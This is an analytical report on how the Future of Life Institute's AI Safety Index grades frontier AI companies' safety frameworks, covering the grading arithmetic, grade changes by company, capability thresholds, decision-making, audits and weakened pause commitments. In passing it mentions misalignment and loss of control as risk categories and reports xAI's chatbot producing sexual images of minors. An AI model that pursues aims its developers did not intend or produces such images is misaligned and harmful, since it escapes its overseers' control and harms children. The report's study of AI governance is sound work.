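# How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' safety frameworks

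## What is graded, and how is a grade reached?

The AI Safety Index grades the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has published four editions, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. For each edition, FLI collects evidence and gives it to a panel of outside experts, who grade every company from A+ to F in each of six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. In the safety frameworks domain, the experts grade a company's written safety framework.

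A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), its purpose is to keep the risks of developing and deploying such models at an acceptable level. The three best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company describes in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. It tests its models for signs that they have reached the threshold and sets out the stronger safeguards that a model at that level needs.

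Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in 2023. The practice spread after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that point. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues counted 13 further companies that had signalled they would publish frameworks by February 2025. The pledge was voluntary, and not all signatories have kept it. All six companies in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had signed, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework. By the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta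 and xAI had published theirs too. Z.ai, which signed in 2024 under its old name of Zhipu AI, still had not.

FLI hopes that public comparison will push companies to compete on safety. Over four editions, the Index has grown from six companies to nine, including three Chinese firms and, since July 2026, the French company Mistral. Each domain has several indicators, which are the topics FLI gathers evidence on. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators, four of them in the Safety Frameworks domain.

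### The four indicators

The four come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management and publishes ratings of its own.

FLI grades risk identification first. It looks at which known risks the company covers, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It also looks at how the company searches for risks that nobody has listed yet, for instance through open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed script. Finally, it looks at the company's threat modelling, which means tracing step by step how a model could cause a catastrophe.

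Risk analysis and evaluation is the most technical of the four. It starts from the company's risk tolerance, the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no figure for the highest probability of such harm it would accept.

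Nobody can test a model directly against a tolerance stated as a number of deaths, so SaferAI's scheme translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) shows that a risk has reached a set level. A key control indicator (KCI) shows that a safeguard works well enough for that level. A good framework links them in the form "if KRI, then KCI".

Suppose a company tests whether its model helps untrained people plan how to grow a dangerous virus. Its KRI might be that 30% of novices with access to the model produce a plan that experts judge workable. Its KCI might be that hired attackers, given 500 hours, get a useful answer past the safeguards on fewer than one in a thousand dangerous questions. If the model reaches the KRI, the company may release it only once the safeguards meet the KCI. An outsider with both test results could then tell whether the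 company had followed its framework.

Google DeepMind's framework contains pairs roughly like this. It recommends security level 3, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. But the capabilities and security levels are both described in words, so someone at the company still has to judge when a model has reached a given capability.

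Risk treatment covers safeguards. FLI asks who can get access to the model (containment), what measures the company takes against misuse and accidents once the model is in use, and what positive evidence it has that the model is safe (assurance). FLI also asks whether the company monitors its risk and control indicators from training through deployment. The last indicator, risk governance, covers who answers for a risk, who decides on a release, who can independently challenge that decision, whether staff can raise concerns, and what the company discloses.

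FLI's original list for this domain, in 2024, had eight indicators: risk domains, risk thresholds, model evaluations, decision making, risk mitigations, conditional pauses, adherence and assurance. FLI drew that structure from work by the Centre for the Governance of AI, including the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) introduced SaferAI's four indicators, and SaferAI also analyzed the frameworks for that edition. In Summer 2026 FLI still used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but left all the scoring to the panel.

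Grades from 2024 and 2026 are based on somewhat different questions. The 2024 list had a separate item for conditional pauses, which are promises to stop work if the required safeguards are not in place. The current list does not, but reviewers still consider these promises under broader headings.

### From evidence to letter

Anthropic's framework, for example, received a B- in Summer 2026. FLI's staff began with an evidence sheet, a large table with a row for each part of the four indicators and a column for each company, though some companies without a framework share a column. The cells hold short summaries, mostly with page references. Anthropic's column covers the 29 April 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026, a companion text that uses the lower harm thresholds in new laws. For companies without a framework, FLI lists the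 general commitments they have signed.

FLI places the companies' columns next to the matching passages from the European Union's code of practice for AI and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also includes a summary of Chinese rules so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices. FLI tells reviewers to treat all this material as background, not as a grading rubric.

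FLI fills some of the gaps with a survey of 35 questions, which it emailed to the nine companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Most of the questions concern whistleblowing and outside testing, so the survey matters less for safety frameworks than for other domains. In Anthropic's column, it supports the entry on the company's safety research teams.

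FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the sheets to the panel the same day. The seven reviewers included machine-learning professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford. A reviewer enters a letter for each company, with a plus or minus if wanted, and may add a justification. To keep the reviewers roughly in line with one another, FLI gives them a scale for the domain:

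| Letter | What the reviewer should have found |
|---|---|
| A | A full framework that identifies and models the large-scale risks, with clear thresholds, safeguards and governance, good documentation and firm accountability |
| B | A solid framework that covers the main risks, with defined thresholds and oversight and only small gaps |
| C | A basic framework that names risks and safeguards but is unclear on thresholds or on governance |
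| D | A weak framework, vague about risks and safeguards, with responsibilities poorly defined |
| F | No credible framework |

For the leading companies, the boundary between B and C matters most, and it depends on the meaning of "defined". FLI lets each reviewer decide whether a threshold counts as defined if the company describes it in a paragraph without giving a number. It also sets no weights for the four indicators, so one reviewer may grade mainly on governance and another mainly on thresholds. Not every reviewer grades every domain. In 2024 at least four people graded each domain, but FLI's account of the Summer 2026 method gives no minimum.

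FLI then takes the unweighted average of the reviewers' grades. It keeps the individual grades secret "to ensure candid assessment", according to the web page for the Summer 2025 edition.

### The arithmetic of the letters

FLI averages letter grades by converting them to numbers on the American grade-point scale. A+ is worth 4.3, A 4.0, A- 3.7, B+ 3.3, B 3.0, B- 2.7, C+ 2.3, and so on in the same steps down to D- at 0.7 and F at 0. A company's score in each domain is the mean of the reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the equally weighted mean of its six domain scores.

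FLI says only that it uses the scale "for grade boundaries" when it converts an average back into a letter. The published figures fit a rule of rounding down, in which a score gets the highest letter whose value it reaches. For example, OpenAI's overall score in Summer 2026 was 2.28, just below the 2.3 where C+ starts, and the scorecard shows a C.

The rule is an inference, but a well-supported one. It reproduces the scorecard letters for all 30 overall scores in the four editions and all 36 domain letters in the 2024 edition, which printed the panel's mean beside each letter. Rounding to the nearest letter would get six of the nine overall grades in Summer 2026 wrong. The one exception to the rule is in the Summer 2026 text, where OpenAI's 2.28 is described as a C+. Someone may have rounded it to 2.3 before looking up the letter.

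Because letter grades have fixed cutoffs, a tiny change in score can look significant. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI an overall score of 2.31, a C+. Half a year later, its score had dropped by 0.03 points and its grade had fallen to C.

The Summer 2026 scorecard gives only letters for the domains, and some information disappears with the decimals. Anthropic's six letters were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Put the value of each letter in its place and the average is

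(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

FLI published 2.66. If each letter marks the bottom of its band, this gap is expected, because the true domain scores are at or above the values of their letters. The other eight companies have gaps in the same direction, from 0.06 to 0.31 points.

So a B- for a safety framework means that the panel's mean was at least 2.7 and below 3.0, though the typical reviewer may have given a different grade. Five reviewers who gave B, B, B, B- and C+ would average 2.8. So would five who gave A-, B, B, C+ and C, although they disagree far more. Because individual grades are secret, readers cannot tell how much a panel disagreed. One reviewer can also have a large effect on the mean. Changing one reviewer's grade by a full letter shifts the mean by 0.14 if seven people grade the domain and by 0.25 if four do, and most grade bands are only 0.3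 or 0.4 wide.

The F band is wider, from 0 to 0.7. In 2024 three companies had no framework, which should mean a zero under the wording of the current scale. Their mean score was 0.35, so some reviewers must have given them more than an F.

### Limits of the method

FLI acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. It works mainly from what companies choose to publish and cannot check their claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Often it cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. The assessment misses practices that leave no public trace, such as spending on the protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and probably gives safety culture less credit than it should. FLI also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers decide how to weigh the indicators makes grading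 somewhat less consistent.

Limited disclosure is less of a problem in this domain than in others, because a framework is by nature a public document. Unverified claims are more of a problem, because the grade is mainly for the written policy, and a company can write an excellent policy and follow it badly. One of FLI's criteria for choosing indicators in Summer 2025 was a preference for demonstrated measures over stated commitments. This domain fits that preference poorly because it is made up of stated commitments. FLI assesses the testing that companies actually carry out in the separate risk assessment domain.

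FLI grades against fixed standards, not on a curve, so that expectations stay the same whatever a company's size or home country. It gives reviewers discretion so that they can emphasize what they consider most critical, and it looks for indicators on which public evidence shows real differences between companies. Alaga and colleagues suggested applying their own rubric through surveys, Delphi studies or audits. FLI's procedure is closest to a survey of experts. In a Delphi study, the experts would see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own, which would help with the hidden disagreement. An audit could check claims against what happens inside the company, but only if the company gave the auditors access.

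The evidence sheet also deserves some caution, because FLI's staff add their own assessments to the passages they copy out. In OpenAI's column they write that the company offers no clear mapping from its thresholds to specific tests, and in xAI's column that its safeguards do not correspond to its thresholds. Both assessments may well be right, but the reviewers see them before making their own.

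FLI, which runs the index, is not a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying in the July 2026 release, "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff." A year earlier, Tegmark called for legally binding safety standards when the Summer 2025 edition launched. FLI chooses the companies, the indicators and the panel. In the information sharing domain, it counts whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This affects the overall grade but not the grade for frameworks.

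FLI responds that it does not give the grades itself. It says it picks reviewers who have expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence sheets and survey answers so anyone can check what the panel saw. This is a fair response to doubts about the evidence, but a weaker one to doubts about the grading, because outsiders cannot retrace how the panel got from the evidence to a letter grade. Several reviewers also hold strong public views on the dangers of AI. A severe panel would probably lower every company's grade, so the ranking of the companies is likely to be more reliable than the letter grades.

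## What grades have the companies received, and why did they change?

Anthropic has had the highest grade for its safety framework in all four editions of the Index, and OpenAI the second highest. Google DeepMind has come third each time, though it tied with Meta and xAI in Summer 2025. The grades have changed much more than the ranking. Anthropic rose from a D+ in December 2024 to a B- in July 2026, the best grade the panel has given any company in this domain.

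The table combines the grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports of 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. The panel's mean score is in brackets where FLI published one, followed by the version of the framework in force at the time.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.67): October 2024 | C (2.15): v2.2, May 2025 | C+ (2.65): v2.2, May 2025 | B-: 29 April 2026 |
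| OpenAI | D- (0.90): beta, December 2023 | C (2.00): v2, April 2025 | C+ (2.55): v2, April 2025 | C+: v2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | D- (0.80): v1, May 2024 | D+ (1.50): v2.0, February 2025 | C+ (2.45): v3.0, September 2025 | C: updated framework |
| Meta | F (0.35): none | D+ (1.50): v1.1, February 2025 | D+ (1.62): v1.1, February 2025 | C-: April 2026 |
| xAI | F (0.35): none | D+ (1.50): draft, February 2025 | D+ (1.50): August 2025 | D: August 2025 |
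| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F (0.35): none | F (0): none | D- (0.88): none | D-: none |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | F (0.55): none | D-: none |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0): none | F (0.55): none | F: none |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F: none |

### The rise after 2024

Every company that had a framework by July 2025 scored higher than it had in December 2024. Meta and xAI went from F to D+ by publishing their first frameworks. OpenAI gained 1.1 points after replacing a framework it had labelled a beta. Google DeepMind's earlier framework was also provisional, and the company did not expect to fully implement it until early 2025.

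In 2024, the index's reviewers found that the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge whether they would work. They preferred Anthropic's because it explained how the company would carry it out. One reviewer wanted a more precise definition of catastrophe. By Summer 2025, the reviewers named strengths in most of the frameworks: Anthropic's approach to identifying and mitigating risks, OpenAI's commitment to publish test results, Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and Meta's threat modelling. They thought the frameworks were slowly improving but all covered too few risks.

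Some of the rise may have come from changes to FLI's grading scale for this domain, which FLI has rewritten more than once. In 2024 a B required a framework that protected society from unacceptable risk with a high degree of confidence, plus robust external oversight of the company's compliance. Even a C required some external oversight. In Summer 2025 FLI dropped the oversight condition, and a B required only that the framework would prevent catastrophic risks with a high degree of confidence. The Summer 2026 scale is based instead on how complete and well defined the document is.

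The change in scale affects what Anthropic's B- means. In July 2025 the panel concluded that it could not be highly confident that any company would prevent a catastrophe. Under the scale used then, that conclusion ruled out a B for every company. Under the 2026 scale, a reviewer who thinks Anthropic's policy is well made can give it a B even while doubting that it would prevent a catastrophe. FLI wrote in July 2026 that even the strongest performers overall "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations".

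### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta since 2025

Anthropic's rise from C+ to B- could reflect an increase in its mean score of anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35 points. Its mean in Winter 2025 was 2.65, and a B- starts at 2.7. If six people graded the domain, one of them raising a B- to a B would have been enough to change the overall grade.

Reviewers called Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five, with definitions, thresholds, tiers of risk and threat modelling. They also gave it credit for accountability, because the company has a Responsible Scaling Officer (an executive who answers for the policy) and provides for outside checks on whether it follows its procedures and for external review of its risk reports. FLI's 2024 evidence sheet already mentioned the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the Winter 2025 panel had noted the provisions for independent audits. The policy's third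 version, from 2026, added the external review of risk reports. The reviewers who praised the framework also sharply criticised Anthropic for weakening its pause commitment in that version. The B- reflects both the praise and the criticism, but the published comments do not show how much each reason counted.

Google DeepMind's grades have fluctuated the most. It gained 0.95 points between the Summer and Winter 2025 editions, more than any other company. The panel liked the new version of its framework for adding two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation of people and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. FLI also reports praise for "introducing early-warning evaluations", which are tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous capability. But FLI's 2024 evidence sheet already describes these evaluations in the company's first framework, which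 got a D-.

In Summer 2026 Google DeepMind fell back to a C, a drop of between 0.15 and 0.45 points in its mean. FLI counted the framework's wider coverage, which now includes models the company uses internally, as progress. Reviewers also approved of how it matches security levels to capabilities, but they criticized its unclear decision-making authority, the lack of any audit, and the loss of earlier promises to pause. The Winter 2025 panel had also been unable to tell whether any internal body could stop a release without the consent of senior executives. The criticism about pausing was new, and it is the most likely reason for the fall.

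Meta's grade rose from D+ to C- after it published a new framework in April 2026. FLI credits the framework with more detail on how Meta identifies risks and models threats, and one reviewer called the threat modelling strong. But the panel found the treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and objected that Meta had narrowed the range of risks it covers and had not disclosed its thresholds. The objection about thresholds is a little surprising, because in Winter 2025 FLI had praised Meta for clear thresholds and for being the only company to base them on outcomes, meaning the harm a model could bring about. The panel's complaint then was that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high. The panel seems to view the new framework less favourably than the old one on thresholds, so the better grade must rest on other parts. The size of the gain is again uncertain, between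 0.08 and 0.38 points.

### The same document, graded again

Frameworks that did not change between editions can show how steady these grades are. If the panel grades against a fixed standard, an unchanged framework should keep roughly the same score.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the best test of whether scores change when the text doesn't, because three panels in a row graded its April 2025 version. It scored 2.00 in July 2025 and 2.55 in December. In July 2026 it received another C+, which means a score between 2.3 and 2.7. Anthropic's policy stayed at version 2.2 between the July and December 2025 grades, and its score rose by 0.50. Meta's rose by only 0.12, even though FLI presented its framework as a new step forward in December, after the Summer panel had already graded it.

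xAI's record is almost the reverse. The company replaced its draft with a finished framework in August 2025, which FLI welcomed, and its score stayed at exactly 1.50. Then it left the document alone and its grade fell to a D, a loss of more than 0.2 points. Its grade therefore held still when the document changed and moved when it did not.

New reviewers are an obvious suspect. Only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have sat on all four panels. Two people joined the panel of six for Winter 2025 and nobody left. But newcomers alone would have had to be remarkably generous to lift OpenAI so far. Suppose that all six earlier members graded this domain both times and kept to their grades. The totals are then

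8 × 2.55 − 6 × 2.00 = 20.4 − 12.0 = 8.4

so the two new members would have had to average 4.2, between an A and an A+. The figure falls if fewer people graded. With three earlier members and both newcomers, the newcomers would have needed an average of about 3.4, a little over a B+. That is possible, but it would still put them more than a full letter above their colleagues. It is more likely that some of the earlier members changed their own grades.

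Reviewers may have graded more generously because FLI changed the evidence it showed them. In Summer 2025, the evidence for this domain consisted largely of SaferAI's percentage ratings, in which the best company, Anthropic, scored 36%. A reviewer who sees a top score of 36% may well hesitate to give any company a B. By Summer 2026, FLI had replaced those ratings with written summaries, and the grading scale was based on the quality of the document rather than confidence that it would prevent a catastrophe. Both changes would tend to help a well-organised framework like OpenAI's. The Winter 2025 panel was not simply more lenient, since it raised the leading companies' grades for risk assessment but cut Anthropic's grade for governance from 3.7 to 2.82.

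Rising expectations cannot explain OpenAI's gain, because they would lower an unchanged document's grade. They better explain xAI's drop. By July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all updated their frameworks, legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States, and FLI had added US state laws to the sheet. Even against an absolute standard, xAI's short framework from August 2025 must have looked thinner beside the other companies' frameworks. The criticisms had hardly changed. In Winter 2025 the panel noted that xAI did not explain how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards, and in Summer 2026 a reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

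xAI's performance in other domains may also have lowered its framework grade. Its overall score on FLI's scorecard fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and for the first time the company did not answer the survey. Reviewers who had just read about its chatbot producing sexual images of minors may have been less inclined to give its framework the benefit of the doubt. This is a guess, and the drop in the framework grade is small enough that one reviewer marking xAI a full letter lower could have caused it.

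xAI's earlier score of 1.50 was in the middle of the D+ band, so its fall to D reflects a real drop in the mean rather than a small change across a grade boundary. OpenAI's letter grade stayed the same in Summer 2026, but its score could have dropped by a quarter of a point without changing the letter. OpenAI also drew new criticism. One reviewer objected that it had rolled back commitments in its "updated" framework by allowing itself to adjust requirements in response to competitors. The update was the April 2025 version, which two earlier panels had already graded.

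The grade for an unchanged document can move by about half a point, so a smaller change is weak evidence that a revised document is better or worse. Anthropic's rise to B-, Meta's rise to C- and Google DeepMind's fall to C are all within that range. The longer trend is stronger evidence, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each gained at least a full point from 2024 to Summer 2026. The easier scale probably contributed, but all four also published a fuller document where they previously had a provisional one, an older one or none.

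### Companies with no framework

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- in Summer 2026 even though neither had published a framework, which should mean an F under the scale. According to FLI, all four companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly more credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral did not get this extra credit, and both received an F.

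Z.ai has a somewhat stronger case than this suggests. In Winter 2025, reviewers noted its promise to disclose system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) to regulators if safety tests put a model above an "unacceptable-risk" threshold. This promise is a small part of a framework because it ties a test result to an action. Alibaba gets credit mainly for a safety strategy that divides the work between the team behind its Qwen models and the company's security team. But outsiders can't tell from the existence of a safety team, however good, when the company would hold back a model, and the main purpose of a framework is to specify that.

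Earlier panels treated missing frameworks differently. The 2024 scale allowed a D for a framework still in development. xAI had told FLI that it was writing one and had already set thresholds for expert-level virology and for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it scored 0.35, the same as Meta and Zhipu. The Summer 2025 scale explicitly gave an F where no framework existed. Zhipu and DeepSeek both scored zero, so every reviewer must have followed that rule. Five months later, Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, scored 0.88 and DeepSeek scored 0.55, although neither had published a framework.

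The Winter 2025 edition was also the first in which FLI gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, which probably helped the Chinese companies. In Summer 2026, FLI wrote for each of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". It is reasonable to take the law into account, because a company that answers to a regulator has less need to write its own rules. But this applies equally to DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose grades now differ. The two had identical scores in Winter 2025, and the difference in their grades may reflect only a small gap between mean scores on either side of 0.7.

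Under these grades, companies also gain less from publishing a framework. xAI, whose framework has numerical thresholds, is graded only one step above two companies that have no framework. When Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in 2025, each gained 1.15 points. If Z.ai published a framework that the panel graded no higher than xAI's, it would gain less than 0.6 points.

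## Can anyone hold a company to its framework?

The Summer 2026 panel concluded that the published frameworks have "weak teeth". According to the Future of Life Institute, the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority, and four of the five companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents contain more checks than this suggests, but each company usually judges for itself whether the conditions for a check have arisen.

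### Thresholds

Companies define catastrophe very differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same figures but also counts serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

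Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no general number for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It describes catastrophic risk as harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It comes closest to a figure for new chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

A figure for harm helps a company decide which dangers to study, but the company can't compare a test result with it directly. Suppose a test shows that access to a model raises the share of novices who can write a workable plan for growing a dangerous virus from 5% to 30%. To turn that into attacks, the company has to guess how many people would try each year, and how many of those with a workable plan could carry it out. If 10 people would try and 1 in 100 could carry out the plan, the model adds

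10 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.025

attacks a year, or one every 40 years. If 100 people would try and 1 in 10 could carry it out, the model adds 2.5 attacks a year. The test result is the same, but the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

OpenAI's two documents show how loosely the harm figures are tied to the thresholds. The dollar figures in their definitions of harm differ by a factor of at least 200, yet their biological thresholds match almost word for word. In both, a model reaches the lower threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the upper one if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the harm figures, the document with the lower figures would presumably have lower thresholds.

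The companies' thresholds for automating AI research come closest to being measurable. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A threefold speed-up could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

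Applying even these numbers takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic revised its threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold has been difficult to make measurable. Under the July wording, the company would not count it as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress from rising. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI research threshold in its earlier policy, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

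The panel asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tie them to levels of risk. It complained that crossing one of xAI's numerical thresholds has no set consequence.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The panel wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group, which would in effect give the advisers a veto.

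The group also depends on staff who can produce good evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. This check is useful because competition would tempt executives to make that argument. But it applies only if someone first judges that marginal risk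 plays a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy.

At Anthropic, the same officer approves decisions about models, oversees the policy and receives reports of breaches. The company limits this conflict of interest somewhat by letting staff report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

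In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report, the assessment of its models' dangers that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full report. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. The company says some of the material is too sensitive to share widely as it grows, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission.

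The other three companies have weaker arrangements. Google DeepMind's decision-making authority remains unclear. The panel found that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions and that xAI has no defined decision-maker and no advisory or oversight body.

### Audits and outside review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late or never reached the Trust, but would not judge whether its conclusions were right.

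Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy shows why the distinction matters. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Any procedural review would catch the delay, but it might overlook the missing techniques if the policy did not specifically require them. The missing techniques matter more for safety, because without them a model can look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

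External reviews of Risk Reports do cover the substance. The reviewers see an almost unredacted report, judge its reasoning and publish their disagreements, and they must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These terms are strong, but the policy requires a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has also redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge the report's conclusions. A model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate research would not trigger a review by itself. Reviewers also receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

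OpenAI promises less in writing. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it "may" seek advice from outside experts, and OpenAI itself assesses the framework at least once every 12 months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that goes further. Since November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have been examining its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These assessors may learn more about the risks than a procedural auditor would. But their stated task is to evaluate the models and safeguards, and OpenAI could pass that evaluation while departing from its framework.

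The panel found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind or xAI, and it told Meta to establish one.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained the best-known pause commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

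Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this promise with narrower ones. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that have crossed the AI research threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
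- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Both also require firm evidence about competitors, so Anthropic can continue when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but neither statement obliges it to do so.

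Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if the company had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

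The panel replies that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. If every company may relax its standards when a competitor does, the least careful company sets the standard for all. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

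The disagreement is partly about how much one company's promise influences the others. Some evidence supports the panel. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its reporting parallels Anthropic's. But copying a document is much easier than stopping work on a model, so companies that adopted similar frameworks might not stop work if Anthropic did.

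Anthropic's argument also justifies a smaller exception than the one the company made. It explains why a company might keep going when a careless competitor is close behind, but not why a company should be free to do so when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI notes that all three would support a pause only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the three has defined what would start or end a pause, or who would judge compliance.

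Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its safety requirements in response to competitors' releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but might now release one that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. According to AiNews, to relax its requirements OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, disclose the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

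Anthropic's rules on marginal risk are more procedural than OpenAI's, which limit how far OpenAI may lower its standards. Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation, and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These rules make the decision more visible and move it up to the board and the Trust.

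The panel also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own.

### OpenAI's halt rule in practice

OpenAI still has a rule that sounds much like a pause commitment. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

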